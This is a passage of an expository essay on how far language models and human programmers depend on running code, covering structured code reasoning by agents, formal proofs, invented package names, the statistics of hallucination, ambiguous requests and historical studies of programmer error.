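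The test files may matter so little because they contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 of these print statements and 5 assertions per problem. A printed value helps only if the agent can tell whether it is right, as with the 3 that `median` returned for four numbers.

An agent can also trace the code by hand, as some software teams once did instead of running their own code, in a practice called Cleanroom. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DeskCheck, an agent that has to do this at every stage: when it looks for the fault, after it drafts a patch, and before it chooses inputs to test. On 731 problems from the harder SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck improved the success rate by 6% to 11% over two standard agents using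 the same models, and cost an average of 14 cents more per problem.

In one of these problems, a new function had to stop with an error when called from the program's parent process. A standard agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test for this, gave up and submitted a patch with the wrong condition. DeskCheck drafted the same patch, traced it without running it, found that the error would not occur when it should, and corrected the condition. DeskCheck still runs tests at the end, so its results support adding careful reasoning to execution more than replacing execution with reasoning.

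### Judging patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026), two researchers at Meta, tested how well an agent can reason about a project's code without running the project. They gave the agent two patches for the same fault and asked whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. The agent could search and read the whole project and run small, separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves. The researchers knew the correct answers from actual test runs.

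One pair of patches changed how the web framework Django prints the last two digits of a year before 1000:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

When the agent reasoned freely, it wrongly concluded that the two patches were equivalent. For the year 476, patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100 and prints 76, while patch 1 stops with an error. Patch 1 calls `format`, and Python's built-in function of that name would pad the year to `0476`, whose last two characters are also 76. But the same file in Django defines its own `format`, which takes precedence over the built-in one. It expects a date and fails on the number 476, which has no day. Calling the function once would have exposed the mistake, and so would reading its definition on line 340.

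Ugare and Chandra made the agent fill in a written argument before it answered:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, trace the code under both patches and say whether the test passes.
3. Describe a test whose result differs, or explain why there is none.
4. Draw the conclusion.

In the Django case, the second step led the agent to look up `format` and find the error. The researchers call this method semi-formal reasoning because it has the structure of a proof but is written in ordinary language.

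They tried it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, including many that looked alike but behaved differently. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Free reasoning | Structured argument |
|---|---|---|
| Same test results, judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Different test results, judged correctly | 55 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| All pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
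| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The structured argument halved the errors, mostly because the agent reported fewer differences that did not exist. The agent caught only three more of the real differences and still missed 12 of 70. A missed difference is usually the worse mistake when deciding whether to accept a patch, since it can let faulty code through.

Ugare and Chandra then used 200 patches written by another agent, half of them wrong, and had the verifier compare each with the project's own fix. Opus 4.5 was right 93.0% of the time with the structured argument and 87.0% with free reasoning. It scored 86.0% when it saw only the problem description and the two patches and had to answer in a single reply. A measure of how much the patches' text overlapped reached 73% accuracy. The verifier could read the correct fix and the tests that decided whether a patch was right, which a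 programmer writing something new does not have.

The remaining errors were of three kinds, all of which running the tests would have caught. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it fully. When the source of an outside library was missing, it guessed the library's behaviour from its function names. In other cases it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that no test would be affected.

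The method helped less in other tests. With it, Opus 4.5 listed every faulty location among its first five guesses for 47.8% of 90 faults in Java projects, up from 43.3%, while the smaller Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On one question about a Python project, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed a check in code that ran later, and it confidently gave a wrong answer.

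In *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model submits its argument one claim at a time to ordinary software, which rejects any final verdict that contradicts the accepted claims or leaves a required step open. On a newer collection of problems, the method raised GLM-5's score for identifying bad patches from 0.256 to 0.543, where 1 means rejecting every bad patch and no good one. It also beat Ugare and Chandra's method. The software can confirm that a cited line of code exists, but not that it supports the claim.

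When He and colleagues allowed execution, they counted a suspected crash as confirmed only if running the software reproduced it. Their agent confirmed 293 of 475 suspected cases in which a program uses a missing value, compared with 253 for an ordinary agent. It also needed 35% fewer runs in their efficiency measurements. Reasoning thus made execution more productive by helping the agent choose what to run.

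### Proofs that a computer checks

A test covers one input, while a proof can cover every input at once. For `sum_to`, the claim to prove is that the function returns $n(n+1)/2$ for every whole number n from zero up. Before the first round of the loop, `total` is 0. Suppose that after $k$ rounds it is $k(k+1)/2$. The next round adds $k+1$, and

$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2} + (k+1) = \frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}$$

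so the formula also holds after $k+1$ rounds. A loop over `range(1, n + 1)` has n rounds, which proves the claim. For any n above zero, the faulty loop has only n − 1 rounds and returns $(n-1)n/2$, so no valid proof of the claim exists for it.

In a language such as Lean, a proof checker checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) thinks this suits language models very well, because if a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. Willison made the same argument about invented methods, but a proof checker also catches wrong reasoning that would never cause an error message in Python.

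A model that works with a proof checker still gets outside feedback, because the checker is a separate program that runs and reports errors in the model's argument rather than its code. No such program checks Ugare and Chandra's written arguments.

Until recently, proving properties of software took far too long for most programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, and the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

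According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these guarantees are limited to 239 entry points that developers had set up for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to make it fail. The proofs address whether the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

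A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than a proof that it gives the right answer. The faulty `sum_to` returns a number for every n, so a proof that it never crashes would succeed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof holds only for the written specification and model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point does not depend on that. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove.

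### What running cannot settle

Running a program once shows what it does with one input. In a SWE-bench Pro problem that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a function to recognise items in a library catalogue that are not books. The function correctly handled all four values the agent tried: `DVD`, `Audiobook`, `paperback` and `Hardcover`. The agent never tried lowercase `dvd`, which the function misclassifies as a book, and the patch failed the hidden tests.

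Even a mistake that causes an immediate error can stay hidden if the program is never run on the inputs that trigger it. Luu asked agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to write a decoder for zstd, a format for compressed files, from its official description. Of 40 decoders written in Clojure at medium effort, 36 failed hidden tests because they used a conversion that stops with an error on byte values from 128 to 255. At the highest effort setting, 5 of 40 failed for this reason. The agents that failed had not checked enough byte values to find the problem, although there are only 256. Testing every pair of inputs to a function of two 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

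Some faults depend on timing as well as on the input. Suppose two parts of a program run at the same time, and each adds 1 to a shared counter by reading its value and then writing back the result. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and four of these lose an addition. In practice one part nearly always finishes before the other begins, so the fault might appear once in 100,000 runs. A thousand test runs would then have about a 1% chance of catching it.

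A tool for TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, can check every order of steps in a model of the program. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, the TLA+ teacher Hillel Wayne (2026) relays a report by Claude Code's creator that Claude Opus used TLA+ to find faults of this kind in code. Tolmach and Klaus add that the exercise, which relied mainly on Lean, led to 16 sets of fixes for Anthropic's own agent software. Wayne cautions that somebody has to state a property before a tool can check it, that TLA+ cannot express every property, and that a correct design can still be implemented incorrectly.

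Other runs are too slow, too hard to set up, or too dangerous to use as a check. Lin and colleagues note that a full set of tests can take hours, and that each project needs a working installation with the right versions of everything it uses. A script that deletes old customer records or sends payments can do damage the first time it runs. Programmers therefore try such a script on a copy of the system, with made-up records and a stand-in for the payment service, but this doesn't test any differences between the copy and the real system.

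## Errors about libraries, environments and intentions

A model could trace every line of a program correctly and still write the wrong program because it lacks a fact, such as the name of a package, the clock setting of a server, or what the user meant. Training on execution traces supplies such a fact only if a trace contains it.

### What would reveal each mistake

Suppose a company asks a model for a script that emails every customer whose subscription ends this month. The script could go wrong in several ways:

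| What would reveal the mistake | Missing fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler, an installer or an import | Whether something exists | The script imports a package that nobody has published |
| A test | What a real function does | JavaScript numbers the months from 0, so the script treats month 1 as January when it is February |
| A look at the deployed system | How that system is set up | The server's clock runs on London time, so customers in Tokyo get the email a day late |
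| A question to the user | What the user wants | "This month" could mean the calendar month or the next 30 days |

Running the script on a laptop exposes the missing package immediately. Both versions of "this month" run without an error on either the laptop or the server, so somebody has to check the result to notice the wrong month. The clock problem may appear only on the server.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate invented content from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A debugger could fix a loop that stops one step early, but not an import of a package that does not exist, because someone has to choose a different package. They gave 17 open models 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy. Of the 2,542 responses with invented content,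 47% would fail when the code tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. Another 43% could run normally and were wrong only in what a name, a comment or the explanation claimed.

An import check would therefore catch about half of these inventions. The proportion may differ in everyday work, since the researchers designed most of the requests to provoke invention. Purdue University's *LLM Code Error* ranked mistakes by older models. GPT-4's most common errors were faulty logic and wrong conditions, and undefined names were the least common type listed.

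### Writing a fact and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain statistically why next-token training leads to invented facts. They compare generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model that would do badly at judging must also make errors when generating, even if its training text contains no errors.

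Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that it gives to statements in $\mathcal{E}$. The classification test is an equal mixture of statements from the training text and randomly chosen errors. To use the model as a classifier, one counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

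$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each implies errors in what the model writes:

- It can accept wrong statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if the classifier accepts 10% of all possible errors, the model produces those errors at least 10% of the time.
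- It can reject valid statements. If 30% of the training text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must also place 30% of its output there. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be errors.

In this example, the classifier is wrong on 20% of the test, the average of 10% and 30%. Doubling that gives 40%, the total from the two kinds of failure before the small corrections.

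### A library function seen once

A little-used library for a laboratory sensor might have a function `set_mode` that takes a number from 0 to 255, where the manufacturer arbitrarily chose 173 to start continuous measurement. A model that has never read this number can do no better than give each value a probability of 1/256. One value is valid and 255 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/255 and every value falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects everything, which makes it wrong on half the test. With $\delta = 0$, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/255, or 99.6%. The model's actual error rate is 255/256, also 99.6%.

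A corpus contains many such facts, some of them only once. Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear only once to estimate how many facts the corpus leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, the next item has about a one-in-five chance of being new.

For facts without any pattern, let $N$ be the number of training examples that pair a question with an answer, and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that get an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. Then with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

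$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $w$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples like the sensor code, and 20 million of them are the only example for their function. The singleton rate is 20%, and the two corrections subtract 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must be wrong on at least 17.7% of new questions drawn in the same way. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the lower bound is close to the best achievable rate. The unavoidable errors concern functions that the corpus never covered, not functions that appear in it once, which a model may well remember.

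Most facts about libraries are easier to guess than the sensor code. A programmer who has never used a function can guess that an argument called `timeout` is a number of seconds, and so can a model. The theorem applies only to what convention does not determine, such as which of several plausible names the developers chose. Popular libraries also appear in training text thousands of times. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) studied code that chatbots wrote for users. No module name that occurred in hundreds of programs was invented, while 13 of 21 invented JavaScript packages occurred only once. These counts come from the chatbots' output, not their training text, so they are only indirect evidence that models make fewer errors about libraries that are common in training text.

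### Saying "I don't know" or looking it up

These bounds do not show that language models must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid all errors by responding "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, so $\delta$ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Next-token training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model can lower its loss by correcting any mismatch at the threshold. They conclude that these errors are inevitable only for base models.

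A model with tools can also look up the missing fact. A coding agent could find 173 in the sensor library's documentation or in its installed source code. Trying different numbers would be less useful, since `set_mode(12)` might run without an error but put the sensor in the wrong mode.

Later training can discourage a model from answering "I don't know". Under pass-or-fail grading, that answer scores zero, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. SWE-bench grades this way, and so do many of the test-based rewards that developers use in reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then lose three points on average. They also note that access to search does not remove the incentive to guess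 when the search finds nothing.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of this theory counted something as a fact only if it belonged to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a correct program unlike those documents would be a hallucination. The 2025 version allows any definition of an error, so a researcher can count a failed function call as an error.

### Packages that nobody had published

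Package names are a good test of these ideas, because a public registry lists every one that exists. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands in the answers, and asked each model which packages its code and the original task would require. They then checked each name against the registries' lists from January 2024.

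Of 2.23 million package names generated by 16 language models, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. All 16 models invented Python packages more often when prompts concerned topics that had become popular in the past year, which fits the argument about facts that are rare in the training text. Of the 76,489 invented Python names, 6,705 were real JavaScript packages and only 133 had belonged to Python packages that were later deleted, so deletion explains almost none of the invented names.

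When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names reappeared every time and 39% never reappeared. Choosing a model's most probable answer would therefore still produce many of them.

The models could often recognise package names they had invented. Three of four were right more than 75% of the time when asked whether a given name was a valid Python package. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' bound, which implies that poor recognition leads to errors but does not rule out errors when recognition is good. A model may write a name that it would reject if asked. However, *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that a model accepted real and invented names of skills, which are add-ons for coding agents, at nearly the same rate. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

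### Newer models and better tools

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group. The lowest rate was about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study.

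The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages. An import statement names a module, which may have a different name from the package that provides it. Python programmers install `PyYAML` but import `yaml`, for example. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted many such correct imports as inventions, and fixing this and other problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The models also worked without tools, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that can search a registry.

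All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to packages by informal names. If so, the corpus contains information about these packages, but it is misleading.

Size helps less with invented names than with impossible tasks. Dasu and colleagues' requests included tasks that violate a known theorem, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked for a package, function or feature with a believable name that does not exist. The table shows how often models responded with invented content:

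| Size of model | Impossible tasks | Believable names that do not exist | JavaScript and Rust packages among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

These rates are much higher than Churilov's because the user's request already contained the false name. Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict the difference between the columns. A model can learn a general principle about what is impossible and apply it to a new request, but no principle determines which believable names somebody has registered. The comparison between sizes is rough, since most of the larger models were also newer. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which differ mainly in size, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one did slightly better on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) and no better on believable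 names (80% against 79%).

The models detected a misspelled version of a real package name 86% of the time. They also made things up more often when a request resembled routine work, such as an example for internal documentation (64%), than when it was a casual question (44%). A tendency to comply with unusual requests therefore does not fully explain the fabrications.

Looking up package names makes models invent fewer packages but doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving models retrieved information lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues reduced one model's rate to 2.7% by fine-tuning it on answers with valid names, but its score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring package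 names as the model writes them.

Even a perfect check that a package exists would not catch a package published by an attacker or a real package that does the wrong job. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 package names invented by models had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the study. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files, but the package with that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015. It would install successfully, and the mistake would appear only when the program tried to use it.

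### A crash caused by two file names

Some of the facts a model lacks concern one particular machine. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a crash in Vendetect, the security company's tool for finding copied source code, when a developer ran it on a project. Claude read the code and the error record, blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, and rewrote it as a loop. The tool stopped crashing, but it no longer produced output and its unit tests failed.

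The real cause was in the developer's project, which contained two files whose names differed only in the capitalization of the first letter. The developer was using macOS, which treats such names as the same by default, so the version-control program Git stopped with an error. Vendetect reported that error, followed by a long record of where in its own code the error had occurred. The engineer who wrote Vendetect found this by restoring the original code and reproducing the crash on another Mac.

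Claude had the error record from running the code but still drew the wrong conclusion because it did not take the file system into account. The existing unit tests would have shown that the repair was bad, but not what had caused the crash. This is one anecdote about one model, but it shows why an agent may need access to the system where a fault occurred. On a Linux machine, where file names are usually case-sensitive, the agent might never have seen the crash.

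### A request with two readings

"This month" in the request for the email script is a different kind of problem, because the missing fact is what the user has in mind. Bender and Koller defined meaning by such intentions. Cheng and Cotterell work out how often a listener can recover them from words alone. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written $H$. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If $M$ is the intended meaning, $U$ the words and $C$ the context, then

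$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words. The first term on the right is the part that would remain even with the full context. The second is the part that context would resolve. Context includes everything outside the current request, such as earlier messages, who the user is and how the company works.

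They then use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to limit the probability $p$ of recovering the right meaning. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings,

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event that happens with probability $p$.

Suppose that half the people who write this request mean the calendar month and half mean the next 30 days. The words then leave one bit of uncertainty. If the company's billing rules would settle the question, the irreducible part is zero and context accounts for the whole bit. With only two meanings, the denominator above is $\log 1$, which is zero, so one has to go back to Fano's inequality itself. If $q = 1 - p$ is the chance of choosing wrongly, it states that

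$$H(M \mid U) \le H_2(q) + q\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)$$

For two equally likely readings this becomes $1 \le H_2(q)$. The entropy of a yes-or-no event reaches one bit only when both outcomes are equally likely, so $q$ must be one half. A model that sees only the request and gives a single answer will be right half the time, whatever it has learned. If four in five users meant the calendar month, the model could be right at most 80% of the time, by always choosing that reading.

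The limit applies to any system that receives only the words, even one trained on unlimited text or with rewards from running code, so it is not a reason to prefer one kind of training over another. Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Mandarin television subtitles, in which speakers often drop pronouns. They calculated that a system with only the subtitle could identify the intended pronoun at most about 93% of the time. Repeating the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time. Small decoders that used the internal states of language models hardly improved on this. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might come closer to the limit.

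A coding model usually has access to more than the request. Suppose the company's existing code or documents make clear what "this month" means in 60% of such cases. An agent that reads them will be right in all of those cases and half of the rest, or 80% overall.

Running code helps a model catch a misread request only if the result depends on what the user meant. For example, the project may already contain a test that runs on 20 February and expects an email to a customer whose subscription ends on 3 March. A script that uses the calendar month would fail this test, and the failure would reveal the intended reading. Without such a test, a script written for either reading runs normally. Any tests the model writes will reflect the reading it has already chosen, so they give the repair cycle no error to correct.

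When a request has two possible readings, the model can also ask one question to settle which the user meant. Cheng and Cotterell's analysis leaves this out because it covers only a single one-way message. The model could also add a setting for each reading and say which is the default. Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover ambiguous requests either, since it judges an answer by the prompt and response alone. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common among the hallucinations in generated code, although some of these requirements were presumably clear enough to follow.

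### Translating one line of C

A request can leave the intention open even when it includes exact code. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three wrote a Python function that returns `n + 1`. The C and Python versions give the same result until `n` reaches the largest value a C `int` can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most machines. The C standard does not define what happens when a program adds 1 to that value. Python integers have no such limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648.

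Ordinary tests would probably miss this. A programmer might check that 5 becomes 6 and −1 becomes 0, and both versions would pass. A thousand random values from the full range would include the largest one with a probability of about 1 in 4.3 million. Someone who did test the largest value would still need to know the right answer, which depends on why the original developer wrote the function as they did:

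| What the original developer relied on | What the Python version should do at 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| The input never gets that large | Anything, since the case never arises |
| Their compiler wraps round to the lowest value | Return −2,147,483,648 |
| Their compiler stops the program on overflow | Stop with an error |

Trail of Bits concludes that no language model can translate the function exactly without knowing what the developer intended. This is too strong as a criticism of the three models, because their translation gives the right result for every input on which C defines one. It would be wrong only if something else in the system relied on what a particular compiler does with other inputs. An engineer could find out what the compiler does by running the old program at its limit. To learn whether anything depends on that behavior, they would have to examine the rest of the system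 or ask the people who built it.

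## How reliable programmers are with and without execution

Many people say language models make programming mistakes because a model trained on text alone cannot run code, as programmers can. This explanation assumes that programmers are reliable because they run code. If so, they should often be wrong about what code does when they can only read it, and they should write much worse programs when they can't run them.

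### Predicting output by hand

Programmers can misread even a single line of code. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest patterns that cause such misreadings, which they called atoms of confusion. They found candidates in entries to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write C programs that are hard to follow.

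In his slides for *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, Gopstein counts programmers as confused if the output they work out by hand differs from the computer's. His example is `'a' + 5`. A reader might expect the text `a5`, but C stores `'a'` as the number 97, so the result is 102. The researchers gave people the same task that CRUXEval gives models, which is to work out a program's output without running it.

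NYU's *Atoms of Confusion* (2017) reports an experiment in which 73 participants each worked through about 50 confusing snippets by hand, along with plainer versions that computed the same results. They made significantly more mistakes on the confusing versions. In another experiment, 43 participants traced larger and more confusing programs, and again made more errors when the confusing patterns were present. Because the plain versions compute the same results, the extra errors came from how the code was written rather than from harder calculations.

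*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) describes a similar experiment with 132 computer science students. Seven of the 14 patterns made the students 2.7 to 56.3 times as likely to make mistakes.

These experiments don't give an error rate for ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose confusing patterns. But such patterns are common. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) searched 14 of the most popular open-source C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found one of 15 such patterns about once every 23 lines. The patterns also correlated with bug fixes. Experienced programmers therefore publish code that others are liable to misread. Most of that code works, presumably in part because people ran it.

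### Holding variables in memory

A programmer who knows every rule of a language can still lose track of the values in a program. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) ran four experiments with 15 people in each. All participants could trace simple Python and were told not to use pen and paper.

The simplest experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten lines such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable. They remembered about seven values on average, and did no better when the variables were named with ordinary nouns instead of single letters.

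Another experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an 11-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and the attempt ended at the first wrong answer. The researchers excluded one participant who usually failed on the first line. Of the remaining 140 attempts, 101 ended in a mistake, and the average attempt reached about line 8.

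They sorted the mistakes by whether mixing up two variables would explain the wrong answer. Suppose `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, and the next line is `k = b - t`, which makes `k` 7. Someone who answers 6 has probably subtracted `x` instead of `t`. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 fitted this pattern and typically came around line 7. The other 48 looked like arithmetic slips and typically came around line 3 or 4.

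These figures imply that participants got roughly one line in ten wrong. Meta's Code World Model got about one step in 1,000 wrong in Rahmani's long programs when he supplied the correct next line each time. This comparison favors the model because it could reread every value it had written, while the participants couldn't reread anything. It would be much fairer if the participants could write down values as they went, as a model does in a chain of thought, or if the model had to answer without writing anything down. The Code World Model was much less accurate on CRUXEval when it answered that way.

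People also avoid tracing when they can. When Crichton and colleagues let participants see the whole program, with each line blurred until the mouse was over it, participants started from the last line in about half of their attempts and looked up values only as needed. Working this way made them return to lines more often than going from top to bottom did. The test programs had no purpose, so participants couldn't guess a result from what the code was for. A programmer who reads `sum_to(250)` recognises a sum and uses the formula, or runs the code, rather than following the loop 250 times.

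So people simulate programs badly, at least without paper. This fits the idea that they depend on running code but doesn't prove it, because a programmer can write a correct loop without tracing it from start to finish. More direct evidence comes from programmers working without a computer.

### A two-hour wait for each run

In the 1960s most programmers handed their program to an operator and came back later for the output. Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer from their own terminals, was new and expensive, and its critics thought it would make programmers lazy and careless. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) describe what they believed were the first controlled experiments comparing the two ways of working, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*.

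In one experiment, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. They wrote the code away from the computer, then debugged one program online, at a terminal, and the other offline, where a staff member ran it on request and the results took two hours. In the other experiment, nine trainees wrote a sorting routine and solved a puzzle with four cubes. Their offline condition was milder, because they ran their own programs and usually waited minutes for another turn, though they had to log out after every attempt.

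| Program | Average debugging hours, online | Average debugging hours, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, experienced programmers | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Maze, experienced programmers | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Sorting, trainees | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Cube puzzle, trainees | 9.2 | 13.6 |

Online debugging was faster on average in every comparison, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. For the experienced programmers, the difference became significant only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for how quickly each person coded. For the trainees, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if online debugging made no difference.

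The experienced programmers' hours also include waiting. The offline group took 15.7 hours longer on the algebra program, or about eight two-hour waits, and 8.3 hours longer on the maze, or about four. Waiting could therefore explain the whole difference, but it cannot explain the trainees' results, because their advantage online was considerably larger than the time they spent waiting for a terminal. Sackman and colleagues suggest that someone who can run a program at any moment does not have to keep remembering the details of the problem.

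Butler Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, objected that the first of these experiments was reported without considering what the numbers meant. Debugging ended only when a program processed a standard set of test inputs without error, so the experiments measured how long programmers took to meet that standard and could not show whether one condition produced more faults. The offline programmers also still ran their code, which makes them more like a coding agent that gets its results slowly than a model that cannot run code.

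Debugging time varied more between programmers than between online and offline work. The algebra program took between 6 and 170 hours to debug, and the maze program between 1 and 26. These ranges combine online and offline work, so that difference accounts for part of the spread, but offline work took only about one and a half to three times as long as online work on average. Any claim that models are less reliable than "a programmer" therefore depends heavily on which programmer they are compared with.

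### Teams that did not run their own code

In Cleanroom development, a method from the 1980s, programmers did not run their own code. They specified a program formally, designed it from the specification and checked it by reasoning and review. A separate group then tested the finished code on inputs chosen at random to resemble real use.

In *Cleanroom software development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) compared 15 teams of three that all built the same system. Ten teams used Cleanroom, and five worked more traditionally, testing their own code as they went. The finished versions had between 800 and 2,300 lines.

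The Cleanroom teams, who could not run their code, wrote programs that met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of the independent tests than those of the traditional teams. This is evidence that programmers don't need to run code to write it reliably. All ten Cleanroom teams delivered every intermediate version on schedule, compared with two of the five traditional teams. Of the Cleanroom developers, 86% said they missed running their programs to some extent, but this had no relation to the quality of their programs.

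The comparison group had only five teams, and the two groups differed in more than whether they could run code. The Cleanroom teams also used formal specifications and systematic review, which might have helped the other teams just as much. The experiment therefore shows that people can replace much of their testing with careful reasoning, but not that running code is useless.

Industrial teams reported similar results on larger programs. *Cleanroom software engineering* (1987) describes three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines: an IBM language product, a helicopter flight program for the US Air Force and a planning system for NASA. The teams found more than 90% of all known defects before anyone ran the code, compared with the more usual 60%. Checking the code this way took no longer than debugging would have.

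These percentages include only the defects that somebody eventually found, and the article's enthusiasm is a reason for some caution. According to the University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience*, most reports of success came from the method's developers, and nobody knows how well it would work in organisations with less skilled and less committed engineers.

Describing Cleanroom as "reasoning" also leaves out how much of the work other people did. If a programmer makes ten mistakes and overlooks 30% of them on rereading, three remain. If a colleague independently overlooks 30% of those, about one remains. A second check helps less when a model rereads its own code, because rereading does not expose the model's false beliefs, which a colleague may not share. Cleanroom testers then ran the code and the programmers repaired what failed, so the project still used execution even though the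 programmers did not run their own code.

### Comparing finished code

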